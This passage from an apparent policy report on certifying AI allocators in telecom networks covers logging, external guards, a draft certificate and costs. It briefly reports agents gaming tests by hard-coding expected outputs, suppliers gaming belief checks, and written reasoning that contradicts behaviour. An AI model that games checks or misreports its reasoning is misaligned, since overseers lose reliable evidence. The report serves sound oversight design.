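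| SIA | Video-streaming agent | 0.65 ms |
| Attention with integrated gradients | Throughput predictor | 2.8 ms |
| SHAP, 16 samples | Throughput predictor | About 15 ms |
| SHAP | Video-streaming agent | 141 ms |
| LIME, which fits a simple formula around one decision | Video-streaming agent | 159 ms |

All of these could fit within a one-second control loop, but none is fast enough for half-millisecond slots. Soundrarajan and colleagues also point out that it is hard to keep explanations consistent with the network's current behaviour because radio conditions change constantly.

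The explanation can come after the decision if the allocator records enough to reconstruct it. A useful record would contain the exact inputs, the model version, the action the model proposed and the action the network carried out. Eftekhari and colleagues recorded both actions for 150,000 simulated decisions. They found that a rule-based check and scoring step changed 22.6% of the proposals. In risky conditions, 16.8% of the proposals had broken a rule, but a log of executed actions alone would have shown no violations.

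Such records can be small. Ten inputs, two actions, a time and a version number fit in about 60 bytes, so an allocator that decides ten times a second for each of three slices would produce roughly 160 megabytes a day per cell. A scheduler that stored 60 bytes for each of 20 users in every slot would produce about 200 gigabytes a day. The scheduler could instead keep only the last few minutes of records, overwriting older ones, and save them only when calls fail or a machine stops.

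Investigators can then rerun the same model on the recorded inputs, away from the live network, and change one input at a time. If raising the connection-attempt counter a hundredfold leaves the storm agent's recommendation unchanged, that counter had no influence on the decision, whatever explanation the agent gave. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends running this kind of "what if" analysis in slower systems and keeping quick decisions and guards close to the radio. An agent that runs on a supplier's language model is harder to replay, because its output can vary from run to run and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

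## What are the arguments for and against requiring evidence of reasoning?

People who want evidence of reasoning generally also want tests of the allocator and fixed limits on it. The debate is about what else a certifier should require, and whether the extra evidence would protect callers and machines or mostly add paperwork.

### Who wants what

Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) take the most demanding position in *6G Needs Agents*, arguing that decisions on capacity, priority and emergency services must be "auditable, transparent, and legally defensible". They say agents should leave traceable records of how they interpreted a goal, divided it into tasks and used their tools, and a separate layer should authorise each action. Their experiments measure the accuracy, speed and memory use of language models, but do not test whether such records would faithfully reflect how the agents reached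 their decisions.

NICT, Japan's national communications research institute, holds a more mixed view. According to its *AI-Native Networks White Paper* (2026), designers of AI-run networks can no longer fix in advance where a decision will be made, on what basis, or by whom. NICT therefore wants audit trails. But when several companies test their systems together, NICT would compare their results under common conditions and leave each company's "internal logic" private.

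The equipment maker Ericsson supports using explanations to find faults in a model. It also warns that a language model's step-by-step account of its own reasoning is unreliable, and it recommends conventional, non-AI safeguards wherever a system acts too fast for people to approve its actions.

The operators' associations GSMA and ETNO (2023) told EU telecoms regulators that the risks were limited and that existing product marking covered them, with "no need for additional certifications". In the same response, they complained that operators cannot assess a model's risks unless its supplier is willing to reveal its inner workings. They therefore opposed a new burden on operators but wanted much the same evidence from suppliers. They wrote this before operators had agents that change live networks, and their view of the risks may have shifted since. The earlier *GSMA-ETNO position paper on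 European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* welcomed the proposed law's focus on how people use AI "rather than the technology itself".

No telecoms regulator appears to have required evidence of reasoning so far. GSMA and ETNO report that BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, suggested disclosing the weights and trade-offs in AI algorithms, because models trained mostly on city data might serve rural areas badly. *Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures* (van der Vorst, Jelicic and colleagues, 2020), written by consultants advising the Dutch regulator, lists transparency rules, certification and audits among the regulator's options.

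In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, the safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) would treat the AI as an untrusted black box and require external monitors and fail-safes. They think good test results are not enough and want a documented argument for why the whole system is safe. That argument should rest on the parts engineers understand, such as the external monitors, and not on the AI's reasoning.

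### Good decisions on bad grounds

An allocator can pass its tests by relying on patterns that will not hold in a crisis. One practitioner quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that evaluation must check whether agents are "cheating", for example by hard-coding the outputs a test expects. An allocator can have a similar flaw without cheating. If it has learned that low block use means an idle cell, it will be right on ordinary days but wrong in a signalling storm, when block use can be low even though the cell is not idle.

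Checking a system's decisions in simulated storms can reveal that it misclassifies storms if that error usually leads to a harmful decision. Often it will not. For example, an allocator might always misclassify a storm as an idle cell but harm callers only when ambulances are busy. Simulations in which ambulances are free would not reveal the error.

| Share of storms in which the error does harm | Chance that 100 simulated storms show no harm |
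|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 50 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |

In every row, comparing the allocator's belief with the simulator's true state would reveal the error in the first storm. This is the best argument for checking beliefs, because it shows that doing so can reveal a fault with far fewer tests. The argument assumes that the allocator has a readable belief and acts on it, and that someone thought to simulate storms.

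A sceptic could object that most wrong estimates are harmless. An allocator that estimates a cell's load at 60% when it is 50% may still divide the capacity well, and a certifier who failed it for that error would reject a useful system. The certifier can avoid this by scoring only errors that matter, such as mistaking an overloaded cell for an idle one.

A live network has no simulator's record to compare with. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a partial solution in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), when discussing how self-driving cars could keep an accurate picture of the road. The system uses its picture to predict what its sensors will report next, and a large error warns that the picture is wrong. Similarly, an agent that believes a cell is idle should predict few connection attempts. If the counter then shows 40 times the normal number, a simple program can raise the alarm before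 the agent switches anything off.

### What investigators need

NICT gives an example of an overload that no single company could explain. An operator's AI adjusts bandwidth at a small local data centre during a surge in traffic. At the same moment, a cloud provider's AI moves work to that data centre because its own site is short of power. Each decision is sensible, but together they overload the data centre. The two companies keep logs in different formats and at different levels of detail, so investigators struggle even to establish what information each system had when it acted.

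One possible argument against requiring reasoning records is that investigators can rerun the model on its recorded inputs. But a rented language model is harder to replay, so the beliefs and text saved at the time may be all that remains. NICT also recommends recording when a decision is made separately from when it is carried out. In the Amazon outage described earlier, those two times would have shown the delay during which a valid plan went out of date.

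The value of a reasoning record depends on what writes it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) rates an agent's reasoning trace as strong evidence against error and unintended drift, but as no evidence against an attacker who controls the component that writes it. This rating is expert judgement and not a test result, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A separate program should therefore write the record.

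### False assurance and convincing stories

Explanations can make a system look safer than it is. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people can manipulate explanations and that human reviewers trust automation too much. They argue that if an independent check confirms a decision, how the decision and its explanation arose need not matter. The experiments described earlier, in which explanations made people accept wrong answers more often, support their warning.

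This is a strong objection to relying on persuasive text but a weak one to logging beliefs and data, because a program can compare those logs with other measurements. Even a written explanation can be useful if software can check its factual statements, such as the number of connection attempts, and reject the proposal when they are false.

A certificate could also make written reasoning less accurate. If examiners rewarded clear and sensible explanations, suppliers would have a reason to train agents to produce them, whether or not they were true. Written reasoning can diverge widely from behaviour, as it did when Yan and Hewitt's models wrote about obeying a word limit while breaking it. The simplest remedy is for the operator to keep the text for investigators and for the examiner not to grade it.

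Suppliers could game a belief test by adding a module that estimates the network's state accurately but that the agent ignores. An examiner can detect this by changing the module's estimate from "overloaded" to "idle" and checking whether the agent's proposal changes. Suppliers can also game tests of decisions, as the practitioner's complaint about hard-coded outputs shows, so the risk of gaming is not an argument for either side.

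### Time, money and secrets

Ferrag and colleagues measured how long language models took to reply on their test equipment. An operator could use these times to estimate how many copies of a model it would need to review 1,000 cells once a minute, if each copy handled one cell at a time.

| Model | Time per reply | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.117 seconds | 2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 5.8 seconds | 97 |
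| Qwen3.6-27B | More than 32 seconds | More than 530 |

A rule that forced operators to replace a small learned policy with a model that writes out its reasoning would be expensive, even if each copy of the model served several requests at once so that fewer copies were needed. Each copy of Qwen needed about 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. The fastest model answered only 22% of the benchmark's questions correctly, while Nemotron was among the most accurate.

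Keeping a record takes far fewer resources than generating the reasoning. If each decision produced 20 kilobytes of inputs, beliefs and text, 1,000 cells would generate about 29 gigabytes a day, or roughly 5 terabytes in six months, which fits on one hard drive. The staff time needed to design the tests and examine the results is a larger burden. Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) asked the EU to wait a year after publishing its technical standards before applying the high-risk rules, because companies cannot begin this work until the standards are final.

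The records may also reveal sensitive information. A log from an emergency slice could show where ambulance crews are working, and one from a factory slice could show when production stops. NICT recommends collecting as little personal data as possible and using methods that protect privacy. An operator could store cell-level totals instead of individual users' data, and release the full record only to an investigator. The totals would omit some details, such as which crew had a weak signal, so the examiner should check that the remaining data are enough to reconstruct a decision.

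### If harm comes from actions, why look further?

Because a wrong belief does no harm until the network acts on it, supporters of guards argue that a certifier should spend the available money on blocking dangerous actions. A guard also works against errors in the AI that no examiner anticipated, as long as the resulting action breaks one of the guard's rules.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard's dependence on an accurate picture of the world is a weakness. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that limiting an agent's actions cannot fully make up for an attack that corrupts what the agent perceives.

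The guard can have its own sensors. Automatic emergency braking in a car, for example, uses a simple radar and does not depend on the self-driving software. Bloomfield and Rushby note that guards this simple give only crude protection and may intervene when they should not. But where an independent guard is good enough, the certifier can check the guard's model of the network instead of the allocator's, which makes the case for examining the allocator's model much weaker.

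### How speed, harm and a safe state change the answer

The time available before the allocator acts limits what anyone can do with evidence. NICT considers human intervention impractical in loops that must respond within milliseconds, but possible in those that take seconds, minutes or hours. The severity of the harm determines how much evidence is worth requiring. If there is a safe state, some of that evidence can wait until after a failure.

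Van der Vorst and colleagues proposed grading telecoms AI by risk, with scores from 1 (lowest) to 10. They gave slicing and resource allocation 5 for both the range of actions available and how much of the network those actions affect. They gave software that computes routes 10 on both. They stress that the real harm also depends on what people use the network for, so an allocator with an emergency slice would deserve closer examination than its scores suggest.

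A graded set of requirements might look like this:

| Decision | Likely harm | Evidence of decisions | Evidence of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks for ordinary users, every half millisecond | A video stalls | Tests and monitoring | None |
| Blocks for factory machines that can stop safely | Lost production | Count of message losses that outlast the survival time | The last few minutes of inputs, saved when a machine stops |
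| Shares for an emergency slice, every minute | Responders lose service | A guard and simulated storms | Inputs and beliefs for every decision |
| Switching off cells or closing gateways | Callers lose every route to help | The same, plus a tested way to reverse the change | The same, plus reasons that an engineer can verify before the change |
| Capacity for power-line protection | A healthy line trips, or a fault persists | Proof that the allocator cannot touch the reserve | None, if the reserve is truly fixed |

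As the last row shows, when a mistake could cause severe harm and there is no easy safe state and no time to correct it, it may be better to take the decision away from the AI altogether than to require more evidence of its reasoning.

### A draft certificate

The certificate below is hypothetical, and its thresholds are invented. It covers one language-model agent that reviews 1,000 cells once a minute and moves blocks between public, emergency and factory slices. The agent cannot switch off cells or change routes. A conventional guard enforces minimum capacities for the emergency and factory slices, and the factory's safety devices stop its machines if messages fail to arrive.

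| Claim | Evidence | Pass | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floors hold | A proof of the guard's rules, and corrupted proposals sent to test equipment | The proof covers every proposal, and none of 10,000 corrupted ones breaches a floor | Independent laboratory |
| The floors are high enough | Peak demand figures from the slices' users, and simulated accidents | Both slices meet their delay limits in the worst case that the users have agreed | Emergency service and factory owner |
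| The agent allocates well in storms | 3,000 simulated storms that the supplier has not seen | No emergency call fails that a fixed split would have carried | Independent laboratory |
| The agent recognises an overloaded cell | Its recorded beliefs in the same storms | Correct within two minutes and until the storm ends, in at least 2,970 runs; altering the belief changes the proposal | Independent laboratory |
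| The agent acts only on sound data | 600 runs with stale, missing or conflicting data, and 600 with sound data | No action in the faulty runs, and action in at least 540 of the sound ones | Independent laboratory |
| Investigators can reconstruct a decision | Records written by a separate program | Outsiders find the cause of at least 18 of 20 planted errors, within a day each | Regulator |
| The operator can take over | 20 drills, some with the main management link cut | A fixed split is in force within a minute every time | Operator, with an outside witness |

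By the rule of three, 3,000 storms without a failure would show that the agent fails in fewer than about 1 storm in 1,000, if the storms are independent and the simulator is realistic. Without the test on sound data, an agent could pass by never acting. The record includes the agent's written reasoning, but no claim depends on whether that reasoning sounds convincing.

Someone who wants to certify only behaviour would remove the claim about recognising overloaded cells and simulate more storms instead. Agents whose beliefs nobody can read could then be certified, including some that might allocate better than any agent that passes with that claim in place. However, a misreading that rarely causes harm would be much harder to find.

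Most of these items appear to have no published prices. The figures below are rough estimates of the work involved, in person-days, and assume that a suitable simulator already exists.

| Claim | First certificate | After a model update | Other changes that reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floors hold | 40 | 0 | New guard software or new floors |
| The floors are high enough | 30 | 0 | More responders, new machines or a different radio band |
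| The agent allocates well in storms | 40 | 5 | New radio software, or a fault found in the simulator |
| The agent recognises an overloaded cell | 15 | 5 | New or altered telemetry |
| The agent acts only on sound data | 25 | 5 | A new data source or format |
| Investigators can reconstruct a decision | 30 | 10 | A new record format |
| The operator can take over | 10 | 0 | New management links or procedures |
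| Total | 190 | 25 | |

The first certificate would take 190 days and, at €1,000 a day, cost €190,000, or €190 per cell. The claims about beliefs, data and records account for 70 of those days. Computing adds little, because one copy of the model can work through all 3,000 storms in 100 hours if each storm requires 20 decisions and each decision takes six seconds.

### What a model update reopens

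On these estimates, certifying an update takes about an eighth as much work as certifying the original system, because the guard and the floors do not depend on the model. But monthly updates would take 300 person-days a year, more than the first certificate took. The operator could reduce this by automating the tests or accepting fewer updates.

A seemingly minor update can greatly change an agent. Ferrag and colleagues compressed several models by storing their internal numbers less precisely. One version of IBM's Granite model then needed 4.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 14 and reasoned at least as well as before. But a compressed version of Meta's Llama did substantially worse than the original, answering only 24% of questions correctly. A certifier should therefore treat a compressed copy as a new model, even if the supplier describes it as the same one.

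The operator also has to know that an update has happened. GSMA and ETNO complained that suppliers push updates on their own schedule, which can leave operators unable to test them properly first. The certificate could require the supplier to give notice and the old version to stay in service until the new one passes. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with US defence systems in mind, makes maintaining assurance a separate phase, after preparing for it and establishing it.

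Engineers can test a new version by giving it the same live data as the old version, which continues to run the network, and comparing their proposals without carrying out the new version's. In a week, 1,000 cells would produce about 10 million pairs of proposals. If the two versions disagreed in one case in 1,000, engineers would have about 10,000 disagreements to sort. Recorded beliefs would help them tell whether the versions had read the state of the network differently or responded differently to the same reading.

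Sometimes the operator cannot wait for the new version to pass, for example when the old version has a serious security flaw. The operator could then switch the agent off and use the fixed split in the meantime. NICT points out that there is no common standard for when to take control away from a network's AI, or for who should decide, so the certificate would have to name the person who decides.
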